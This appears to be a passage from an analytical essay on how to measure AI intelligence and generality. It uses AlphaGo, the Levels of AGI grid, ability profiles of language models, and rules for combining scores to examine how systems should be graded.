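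### Chollet's efficiency of learning

François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. He measures how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Without some of its weights, his formula is an average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

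skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

*Generalisation difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond what the system could learn directly from its training. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and *experience* is the relevant information it received while learning.

The measure applies to whatever does the learning. The copies of AlphaGo that played in matches were finished programs that learned nothing from their games, so they were highly skilled but could not improve. AlphaGo Zero's training process did acquire a skill, so we can ask how efficiently it did so.

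AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in three days. A person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, or roughly 1/45 as many. Chollet's formula counts experience rather than hours, so by that standard AlphaGo Zero learned inefficiently, although it became stronger than any human.

KataGo allows a fairer comparison, because Wu recorded its approximate strength at several stages. It reached strong professional level after about one million games, or nine of those imaginary careers. It also had more built-in knowledge than AlphaGo Zero, including inputs that mark certain capturing sequences. In a shorter experiment, Wu found that these inputs and a few other Go-specific aids reduced the training needed by a factor of about 1.55. The extra knowledge replaced some of the experience, which is the kind of exchange Chollet wants to account for.

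Human learners also start with an understanding of shapes, counting and opponents, and they learn from teachers and books that pass on other people's games. Counting only their own games therefore underestimates what went into their skill, so the factors of 45 and nine probably overstate the difference.

The main objection to Chollet's measure is that nobody knows how to quantify priors and experience. His formal definitions use a measure related to Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores how long a computation takes. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and a learning procedure, and these, along with some random numbers, were enough to produce everything that followed. Taken literally, the definitions seem to imply that nearly all the information needed to play Go well was there at the start. AlphaGo Zero's priors would then be enormous and its experience close to zero, even though it played 4.9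 million games against itself.

Chollet also has to choose the range of tasks, and he acknowledges that intelligence is always relative to that choice. So his measure doesn't settle how to divide up domains. It also doesn't measure how much a trained system can do. A program that had learned a thousand jobs very inefficiently would score badly, but it could still do all of them. An employer deciding whether to use it would care more about which jobs it could do and how well.

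## Grading performance and generality separately

The label "weak AI" describes the range of tasks a program can do, but not how well it does them. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a grid that grades both. It divides performance into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and generality into two categories, "narrow" and "general". The paper was published at a machine-learning conference in 2024 and revised again in September 2025.

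Morris and colleagues began by reviewing nine definitions of AGI, and found that some required a system to attempt many kinds of task but not to do them well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, for example, argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could attempt so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that this isn't enough if a model's code or mathematics is unreliable.

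### The grid

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
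| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of skilled adults, meaning adults who have the relevant skill. A test of English writing, for example, would compare a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach that level's threshold on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

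On this grid AlphaGo is an "Exceptional Narrow AI". "Weak AI" refers to its generality (the column), and "the strongest Go player" refers to its performance (the row), so the two labels are compatible. ChatGPT in 2023 had the opposite combination of wide range and modest performance. The grid has no rule for weighing performance against generality, so nobody has to decide which program is at the higher level overall.

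The grid leaves out Searle's question of whether a machine has a mind. Morris and colleagues rejected his "strong AI" as an impractical definition of AGI because scientists don't agree on how to test a machine for consciousness. They also grade autonomy separately, from people doing everything themselves to a fully autonomous AI. A program can therefore be superhuman at chess while people use it only as a training partner.

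### AlphaGo's row

AlphaGo clearly belongs in the narrow column, but its row is harder to justify. It is one level below AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Morris and colleagues justify AlphaFold's level by saying that it does its one task better than the world's top scientists, but they give no reason for AlphaGo's. They call all the placements approximate and say that firm ones would require a standard set of test tasks.

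AlphaGo's match results support different levels for different versions.

| Version | Result | Level it supports |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against a 2-dan professional | 4, if "skilled adults" means people who can play Go |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 4, possibly 5 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 against leading professionals, 3–0 against Ke Jie | 5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5 |

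AlphaGo Lee's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a player exactly as good as Lee Sedol would win at least four games out of five against him about 19% of the time. AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins are much stronger evidence, because even a program with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time. Level 5 here assumes the average-case reading of "superhuman", which only requires a program to beat people who play their normal game.

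Level 4 is thus a reasonable, cautious grade for the program that played Lee Sedol, but it is too low for the later versions. The grid cites papers from both 2016 and 2017 for AlphaGo, so the entry apparently includes AlphaGo Zero. If so, the gap between AlphaGo's grade and AlphaZero's is hard to defend, because AlphaZero's 60–40 win over the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero corresponds to a lead of only about 70 Elo points.

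Perhaps the authors took "outperforms 100% of humans" to mean never losing to a human. Deep Blue and AlphaGo would both fail that rule, since each lost at least one game in the matches that made them famous. But the rule wouldn't clearly favour AlphaZero, whose published results in Go were against another program. The worst-case reading doesn't favour AlphaZero either, because an attacker beat a copy of it in most of their games.

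Other writers have changed AlphaGo's level when citing the grid. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, write that AlphaGo "is rated superhuman". They also give the superhuman threshold as more than 100% of people, which is impossible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cite AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" in a footnote but treat its play as superhuman in the main text. Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, keep AlphaGo at level 4 in their table but write in the text that it beats 90% of skilled adults, which is the threshold for level 3.

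None of these authors doubts that AlphaGo is narrow. The grid successfully separates range from performance, but people still disagree about how to grade performance.

### Whom the percentile counts

A program's percentile is

100 × (people in the comparison class whom it outperforms) / (people in the class),

so it can change a great deal when the class changes. Imagine a country with a million adults, of whom 20,000 know the rules of Go. Of those, 2,000 play regularly in clubs or tournaments, including 20 professionals. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens with any realistic ones.

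Program A plays like a very strong amateur. A hundred people in the country are better than it: 15 professionals and 85 other regular players. Only the national champion is better than program B, and nobody is better than program C.

| Comparison class | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 99.99% (level 4) | 99.9999% (level 4) | 100% (level 5) |
| People who know the rules | 99.5% (level 4) | 99.995% (level 4) | 100% (level 5) |
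| Regular players | 95% (level 3) | 99.95% (level 4) | 100% (level 5) |
| Professionals | 25% (below level 2) | 95% (level 3) | 100% (level 5) |

Program A drops from "Exceptional" to below "Competent" without playing any differently. In the last row it doesn't fit any level, because Level 1 is for systems at most somewhat better than an unskilled human, and program A would beat all but 100 of the million adults.

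Program B shows a problem with small classes. With only 20 professionals, a program that beats all but one is at the 95th percentile, so it can't reach level 4 without also reaching level 5. A class needs at least 100 members for a program to be at the 99th percentile and still have somebody above it.

The rule about skilled adults doesn't settle which class to use. The English example suggests the second row of the table, because many literate, fluent people write poorly, just as many people who know the rules of Go play poorly. But that would make level 4 quite easy to reach. Zen and Crazy Stone, the strong amateur programs that came before AlphaGo, would probably qualify, and they would share a level with AlphaGo Fan, which could beat them even after giving them four handicap stones.

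The authors break their own rule when they justify DALL-E 2's "Expert" level by saying that it makes better images than most people can draw. That is a much lower standard than beating 90% of people who can draw. Cuéllar and colleagues leave out skill and describe the thresholds as shares of "people", which corresponds to the first row. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares systems with "a well-educated adult". Many well-educated adults have never played Go, so that would be a very low standard for the game.

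Morris and colleagues also define the percentiles relative to a sample of skilled adults. Sampling works well for the middle levels but badly for the top one. Program A is better than 99.5% of the people who know the rules, so it would outperform everyone in a random sample of 100 of them about 61% of the time and look superhuman, although 100 people in the country are better. To test for level 5, we have to look for the best players, as DeepMind did when it challenged Lee Sedol and Ke Jie.

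### Above the best human

Program C is at 100% in every row. This makes level 5 the easiest threshold to interpret, because the choice of class doesn't matter as long as it includes the best player. But a percentile can't go above 100%. AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero, and a program that could give Zero three handicap stones would all be at 100%, although Zero is clearly stronger than Master. Elo ratings can still distinguish such programs because they compare the programs with each other.

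A program can also fall below level 5 without changing, if a human overtakes it. Shin Jin-seo's results against KataGo are weak evidence that he is now stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. If he is, that program no longer outperforms every human, even if it did in 2016.

"Outperforms" could also mean several things, and the grid doesn't specify which strategies the humans may use. The economist Mehmet Ismail gives a more exact definition. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, considers two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened, and calls an AGI superhuman if it meets three conditions:

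1. It outperforms a representative human in at least one game.
2. The human doesn't outperform it in any game.
3. Experts on each game judge that its strategy is not below average.

One player outperforms another by having a higher expected payoff over a series of games in which they swap sides equally often.

Ismail proves that no program can meet all three conditions if the human can read its code, always finds the best reply to its strategy, and is unpredictable to the program. His proof uses the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Continuing increases the total payoff, but a player who stops at the right moment gets more than the other.

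- If each player always makes the best reply to the other, the first player stops immediately. In experiments with long versions of the game, most people continue for a while and earn much more. A program that usually stops immediately is therefore below average, and fails the third condition.
- If the program is willing to continue, a human who knows its strategy can choose the best moment to stop and earn more than it does. The program then fails the second condition.

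The proof doesn't rule out a superhuman Go player. In Go one player's win is the other's loss, so a perfect player would win at least half its games if the players swapped colours after each one, even against someone who had read its code. The difficulty arises in games where both players can gain by cooperating.

Ismail's definition is close to the worst-case reading, because the human may study the program as Kellin Pelrine and his colleagues studied KataGo. KataGo would fail the second condition at Go. However, Ismail's human finds the best reply without needing any computing power, while the attack on KataGo took a lot of it. A human who had KataGo's code but no way to search for its weaknesses might gain no advantage from it.

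The definition also combines performance with generality. AlphaGo could meet the first condition but not the other two, because it can't play other games. It would therefore not count as a superhuman AGI, and that result wouldn't reflect how well it plays Go. The grid does reflect this, so it is more useful for describing narrow programs.

### Tasks that human percentiles don't suit

Percentiles work reasonably well for Go because people's abilities at it vary widely. But many adults play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a perfect program can only draw with them. It can't outperform 100% of humans, so it can never reach level 5, even though no better player is possible.

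Tasks that nobody can do cause the opposite problem. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might communicate with animals by analysing patterns in their calls, and they count such abilities as superhuman by definition. By that rule, a program that correctly interpreted one whale call in a hundred would be at level 5 because every human would do worse, so its level wouldn't show whether it performed well.

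A calculator multiplies and Stockfish plays chess better than any human, yet calculator software is at level 0 and Stockfish is at level 5. Level 0 therefore depends on whether something counts as AI, not on how well it performs. This fits poorly with the paper's principle that capabilities should matter, not the processes behind them.

"Levels of AGI" leaves open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, and suggests that the answer may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, it suggests that the better comparison may be a person whose car has modern driver assistance, because that is the realistic alternative. In a Go tournament the realistic alternative is an unaided player, since consulting a program is cheating. A professional who could consult KataGo would easily beat every version of AlphaGo.

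### More than two columns

AlphaGo, AlphaZero's three-game method and a self-driving car would all go in the narrow column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and that we need to know how general a system is to predict its effects. They propose a scale from G.0 to G.5:

- **G.0:** no ability in any domain.
- **G.1:** one specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related domains.
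- **G.2:** a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- **G.3:** several domains that need different cognitive abilities.
- **G.4:** most domains of human cognitive work.
- **G.5:** all of them.

They put AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. The scale still needs a rule for what counts as the system. AlphaZero seems to belong at G.2 if the system is its method, which learned three board games, but at G.1 if the system is a single trained network, which played only one. The scale is also too coarse to separate AlphaGo from KataGo, which can play on many more board sizes.

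Morris and colleagues could accept most of this. They define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given threshold, and that range can be wider or narrower. Adding columns would make the grid more precise without changing its basic idea.

Zhang and colleagues did add one. Their middle column, "Broad", is for systems that handle a diverse set of tasks across several domains. They divide what they call specialised generalist intelligence into three stages:

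1. The system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults in one domain, and at least matches an unskilled person across a wide range of other tasks.
2. It masters about 20% of the typical tasks of everyday life and work, and its general ability is at least equal to that of the median skilled adult.
3. It handles about 90% of tasks at the 90th percentile, with general ability between the 50th and 90th percentiles.

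Unlike the original grid, these stages can describe a generalist with one or more outstanding skills. The 20% figure is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues take it from the rule of thumb that 20% of causes often produce 80% of effects, and infer that 20% of skills would cover nearly 80% of everyday situations, but they offer no evidence that everyday tasks follow this pattern.

Combining separate systems is also an easy way to reach the first stage. Cuéllar and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that one system could write a bedtime story and another could beat any human at Go, but no single system could do both. An engineer could have put AlphaGo and ChatGPT in one box, like the imaginary box with AlphaZero's three networks. By the stated thresholds alone, the box would have been an expert at Go with the general ability of an unskilled person, which is enough for stage 1. Zhang and colleagues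 also expect such systems to keep learning new tasks, which the box would not do, but their thresholds don't include this.

Even with more columns, people can still confuse performance with generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the two scales side by side and describes Morris and colleagues' performance levels as degrees of generality. The mistake is understandable, because a system in the general column moves up a level only by doing better across most of its tasks.

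### Which tasks, and how many of them

The largest gap in the grid is that Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks that a general system must do or say what share of them is enough. Suppose we test a system on n tasks and require it to reach a level on a share q of them. Its general level is then the highest L for which

(number of tasks at level L or above) / n ≥ q.

Suppose a system tested on ten tasks reaches levels 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. If q, the share of tasks on which a system must reach a level to earn it overall, is 70%, this system is a "Competent AGI", because it reaches level 2 on seven tasks. If q is 90%, it is only an "Emerging AGI". We could also raise or lower its level by changing the list of tasks, for example by splitting one of its best tasks into three.

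The authors expect q to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are also inconsistent and still count as generally intelligent. They don't give a figure and call it an open research question. They also argue that nobody could list every task a general system might do, so they want a "living benchmark" that testers can keep adding tasks to. To show that a system hasn't reached a level, testers would need to find tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. Once a system passes most of the benchmark, including new tasks, they think any remaining failures would be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice.

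KataGo is a reason to doubt that last step, because a rare failure is harmless only if nobody has both the motive and the means to cause it. KataGo's failure with rings of stones was very rare in ordinary games, but it mattered a great deal once people learned to produce the rings deliberately.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) scores several definitions of AGI, including the grid, on how well they could settle disputes. The grid does well for explicitly requiring generality and for grading autonomy separately. It gets only partial credit for testability because it comes with a description of a future benchmark but no actual benchmark. It also lacks an established procedure for revising the levels. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the task list more manageable by defining levels for engineering alone, where testers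 can judge the finished designs objectively.

These gaps hardly affect how AlphaGo is classified. Even if Go were one of only ten tasks on the list, AlphaGo would reach a level on just 10% of them, and nobody would set q that low. The grid works best for systems at the extremes of generality, and it classifies much less clearly the broad systems it was mainly meant for.

### The language models of 2023

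Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini at "Emerging AGI" and rated the best language models "Competent" at a few narrow tasks, such as writing short essays and simple coding. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports only something like the second rating, and says Morris and colleagues denied that then-current systems had reached any level of AGI. The ratings date from 2023, so they are no guide to the systems of 2026.

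The names of the levels have held up better than the ratings. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) used "Exceptional AGI (Level 4)" to specify which systems their plan for Google DeepMind's safety research was meant to cover, and left the new risks from superintelligence for later work.

Statements about AGI are harder to compare when they don't specify a level. In February 2026, according to Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, Hassabis put AGI five to eight years away. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that DeepMind believed AGI was close. Whether the company had become more optimistic depends partly on which level each statement referred to.

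Hassabis also said in February that AI systems were "very good at certain things, but very poor at certain things". If q is high, a general system's level depends mostly on the tasks it does worst, so a system could be superhuman at half the tasks on the list and still be an "Emerging AGI".

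## General systems with uneven abilities

AlphaGo plays one game superbly and can do nothing else. A large language model is a neural network trained mainly to continue text, but people can ask it to attempt nearly any task they can put into words. It may do one task like an expert and fail at another that most people find easy. Researchers call this pattern of abilities *jagged*.

### How well language models play Go

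Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, gave language models 1,000 Go positions and asked for the next move. An answer counted as correct if it was one of the moves, at most ten, that KataGo had listed for the position. For comparison, they also tested versions of KataGo that imitate human players of particular grades. The last column gives scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

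| Model | Go positions | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% | 97.6% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 27.3% | 95.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 34.3% | 79.8% |
| KataGo imitating an 18-kyu beginner | 67.4% | – |
| KataGo imitating a 9-dan player | 87.8% | – |
| LoGos, a language model trained on Go | 88.6% | 96.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly every mathematics problem but found an acceptable Go move only about one time in six. All three general models did far worse at Go than a program that imitates beginners.

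These models date from 2024 and early 2025. There seems to be no comparable published test of the general models of 2026, so we don't know whether they still play this badly.

The models also had to work out the position themselves, because they received a list of moves by coordinates rather than a picture of the board. A person doing this from 140 coordinates would make mistakes too. Ma and colleagues found that their own model, LoGos, became less accurate as games got longer. When they added a 19 by 19 grid showing the current position and repeated the training, the model stayed accurate even after 200 moves. The general models therefore probably scored low both because they lost track of the board and because they didn't know good moves.

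LoGos began as Qwen2.5, a general language model. The researchers trained it on about ten million positions that KataGo had annotated, mixed with examples of reasoning in mathematics and programming, and then rewarded it for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly. It remained good at mathematics, and it chooses its moves without using KataGo.

Ma and colleagues say that LoGos plays about as well as professionals. The 1,000 positions are only moderate evidence for this, since even the imitation beginner chose an acceptable move two-thirds of the time. LoGos's lead over the imitation 9-dan is eight positions, which could easily be luck. A player can also choose good moves nearly always and still lose games through occasional blunders.

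Strong amateurs who reviewed a sample of LoGos's answers approved 96.5% of the moves but only a little over half of the explanations. This is some progress over AlphaGo, which couldn't explain its moves at all, but a student would have trouble telling the good explanations from the bad ones.

Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, found a more basic weakness in a version of LoGos that they had trained further on Go terms and commentary. Beginners learn in their first lesson that a move gives *atari* if it leaves an enemy group with one liberty, so that the opponent must respond or lose the group. The researchers made 1,000 pairs of positions that differed by one stone, so that a certain move gave atari in only one position of each pair.

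The model answered correctly for both positions in only 14.6% of the pairs. Tossing a coin for each position would get both right 25% of the time. The model did worse because it usually gave the same answer for both positions, which guarantees one mistake. When it wrongly identified a move as giving atari, it also tended to overrate the move.

Chen and colleagues tested only one fairly small model, and the extra training they gave it may have affected its play. Still, their result suggests that a system's abilities can be uneven even within Go. It may recognize likely moves as a professional would but still have trouble counting liberties, as beginners do.

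### Chess ratings that disagree

The evidence on chess includes models from 2026, but it is less consistent. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online leaderboard, estimates ratings from games against other language models and chess programs. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported the leaders of a different chess ranking. *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026), a critique of the ChessBench benchmark, focuses on how well models keep track of the board. All three cover Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

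| Source | Result for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | 2,178 from 18 games, roughly 2,040 on the international federation's scale |
| Doroshenko | 1,869, the highest of 265 models |
| *chessbench-llm-failures* | "Coherence" of 0.81, where any competent human scores about 1; novice-level play |

A rating of 2,040 would make Gemini a strong club player, which is hard to reconcile with "novice". The two numerical ratings come from different pools of players, so the gap between them means little. Small samples also make the ratings uncertain. The leaderboard's top language model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rating of 2,243 after 13 games, with a 95% confidence interval from 2,038 to 2,449.

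The sources also seem to disagree about illegal moves. The leaderboard reports that 99.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's moves were legal, while ChessBench gives it a coherence of only 0.81. Both could be right if coherence refers to whole games, because a player who makes a legal move 99.7% of the time has about an 81% chance of getting through 70 moves without an illegal one. The match may be a coincidence. Either way, the model plays at club level but occasionally makes illegal moves, such as moving one piece through another, which is unusual for a club player and wouldn't be clear from its rating alone.

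Language models can play much better chess if researchers train them for it. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a version of Meta's Llama with an estimated rating of 2,630, higher than most grandmasters' ratings. This suggests that the type of network isn't what holds general models back. But the rating of a model specialised in chess doesn't show how well a general model plays.

### Reporting a profile

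A single overall level is misleading for a system that can solve competition mathematics but fails at atari. The usual remedy is an **ability profile**, which lists a separate score for each ability.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives an economic argument for this. Users need to know how reliable a model is at their own task, but they usually see only an overall measure of quality. In the simplest version, a model has the correct answers at scattered points along a line and interpolates between them. Users' questions fall into wide gaps more often than narrow ones, so users meet more errors than they would expect from the average gap. If one gap has length 1 and another has length 9, the average is 5, but nine out of ten questions fall into the wide one.

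*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a profile of ten domains based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results correlate. Each domain contributes 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The paper specifies tasks for each domain, many of them adapted from tests for people, and anybody can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. For example, a grader tests long-term memory storage partly by asking the system to recall a story after a delay.

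| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

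The profile is much more informative than the total. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, and a reader couldn't infer either result from its total of 57%. The scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, so we can't use them to judge how the models of late 2026 would do. Different graders could also reach different totals, because some tasks define a pass less precisely than others.

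AlphaGo would presumably score 0%. It can't read a question or look at a picture, and Go isn't one of the domains, because Hendrycks and colleagues measure basic abilities rather than specialised skills. A profile covers only the abilities its designers chose to include, so this one would not show AlphaGo's strength at Go.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), all then at Google DeepMind, propose a different list of ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers propose to build a profile in three steps:

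1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. Its developers should not have seen the tasks, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of these people whom the system outperforms.

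The human sample is the main improvement on Hendrycks's procedure because it replaces the idea of a well-educated adult with actual people's results. It is also a different comparison group from the "skilled adults" in DeepMind's earlier grid.

Burnell and colleagues give hypothetical example profiles and no results for real systems. They say that existing tests cover attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition poorly.

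They suggest that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. Few people would meet this standard, because most have uneven profiles too. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The real share is larger, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. But even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would qualify.

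One of the papers they cite proposes a way to measure the unevenness itself. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) start by converting each score into

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

They cap z at, say, 3 in either direction, so that one extraordinary ability doesn't swamp everything else. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of the capped scores. Their worked example uses a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles:

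| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less uneven. Two tasks are too few to describe a model, and Morris, Altman and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. The example also mixes comparison groups, because the mathematics baseline is expert performance. If both models were measured against ordinary adults, they would look better at mathematics and more uneven.

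The index is useful only alongside the profile or the average, because a low index doesn't mean that a system is good. A program that is equally bad at everything has an index of 0. If we give AlphaGo the maximum of 3 for Go and the minimum of −3 for nine other tasks, its index is 1.8 and its average is −2.4.

### Turning a profile into one number

People still want a single number to rank systems or decide whether one is AGI. Suppose we test three systems in ten equally important domains, one of which is Go, and score each domain from 0 to 100. AlphaGo gets 100 for Go and 0 for everything else. An uneven generalist gets 90 in nine domains but 10 for Go. An even generalist gets 60 in all ten.

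| System | Mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven generalist | 82 | 72 | 50 | 10 |
| Even generalist | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

(The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals.)

The systems' ranking depends on how we combine their scores. The uneven generalist scores higher than the even one on the mean and the geometric mean, but lower on the harmonic mean and the minimum. AlphaGo is last on all four measures, but it would be first if we ranked the systems by their best score.

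The choice of rule amounts to a decision about how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With the mean, 80 extra points in one domain fully compensate for 80 missing points in another. With the minimum, nothing compensates for the worst score. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, covers all these rules with one formula,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores. Setting p to 1 gives the mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. The lower p is, the more a weakness costs.

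Fourati applied the formula to Hendrycks's scores. GPT-5 got 58 on the arithmetic mean (one point more than in the table above), which put it more than halfway to AGI by that measure. It got 16 on the geometric mean and 0 on the harmonic mean. GPT-4 got 27, 0 and 0 on the same three measures.

The figure of 16 depends on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had chosen a number a hundred times smaller, GPT-5 would have scored about 10. He also considered a hypothetical model that scores 30% on memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55.

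Fourati prefers to average M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7. He supports this by noting that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of the way to AGI are different quantities and need not match.

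Weighting the abilities equally is a separate choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage still earns nine points from the pair, as if quick reactions could replace the ability to remember anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall while having "amnesia", and recommend publishing the individual scores along with the total.

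Weights can change the ranking in the example too. If the other nine domains share the remaining weight equally, the even generalist overtakes the uneven one when Go counts for more than 37.5% of the mean, and AlphaGo comes first when Go counts for more than 60%. A Go club looking for a sparring partner would be right to give Go nearly all the weight.

The right rule also depends on how people will use the system. A personal essay, *On Jaggedness*, observes that research often needs only one success, such as a correct proof, while a chatbot that talks to millions of people can do terrible harm with one failure. The best score therefore matters more in research, at least if somebody can check the results, and the worst score matters more for the chatbot.

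Some version of the minimum is attractive for a claim about general intelligence, because "general" suggests that there are no large gaps. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes levels of this kind. To reach a level, a system must pass a threshold in every family of tasks, and its score for each family is its worst result on any set of tests for that family. Strong results on some tests therefore can't make up for weak results on others. However, one badly designed test can keep an otherwise excellent system at a low level, and adding more tests can never raise that level.

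### Is a language model with a Go engine strong at Go?

Suppose somebody connects the uneven generalist to KataGo, so that it sends every Go position to KataGo and repeats the answer. The generalist's Go score rises from 10 to nearly 100, and its minimum score rises from 10 to 90. It now ranks above the even generalist under all four rules, although the language model itself has learned nothing about Go.

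Burnell and colleagues think we should test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't reveal how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if they could, the model's score without its tools wouldn't measure how well the product works for customers. The researchers add that the human brain also consists of connected parts with different functions.

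They admit that if we judge the whole system, the intelligence we attribute to a model depends on the *harness*, the software around it that supplies its inputs, tools and records. They compare this to concluding that people become more intelligent when they use a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

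Their partial solution is to give the human participants the same tools. In Go, a novice with KataGo would play the same moves as the language model with KataGo, so they would win about equally often. The model with KataGo would therefore be superhuman compared with unaided people, but no stronger than a novice who can also use the engine.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such help. They use "capability contortions" to mean workarounds that use a model's strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories may reread a very long record of earlier work each time, and a model that can't reliably recall facts may look them up. They think these workarounds create an illusion of generality and break down on tasks that take days or weeks.

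A customer who wants good Go moves has no reason to care whether the model or a Go engine finds them. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the model can learn an unfamiliar game, because there may be no engine for that game. The system can play Go at a superhuman level even if the model plays it badly, just as AlphaGo can be both narrow and strong.

AlphaGo also combined several components, and its network was far weaker without search, but people still call the combination strong. One difference is that AlphaGo's network guided the search, so a worse network would have produced worse moves. In a system that pairs a language model with KataGo, we could replace the language model with a few lines of code that pass positions to KataGo, and the moves would stay the same. The language model therefore deserves little credit for the moves, though it might deserve some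 if it decided when to consult KataGo or explained the moves well.

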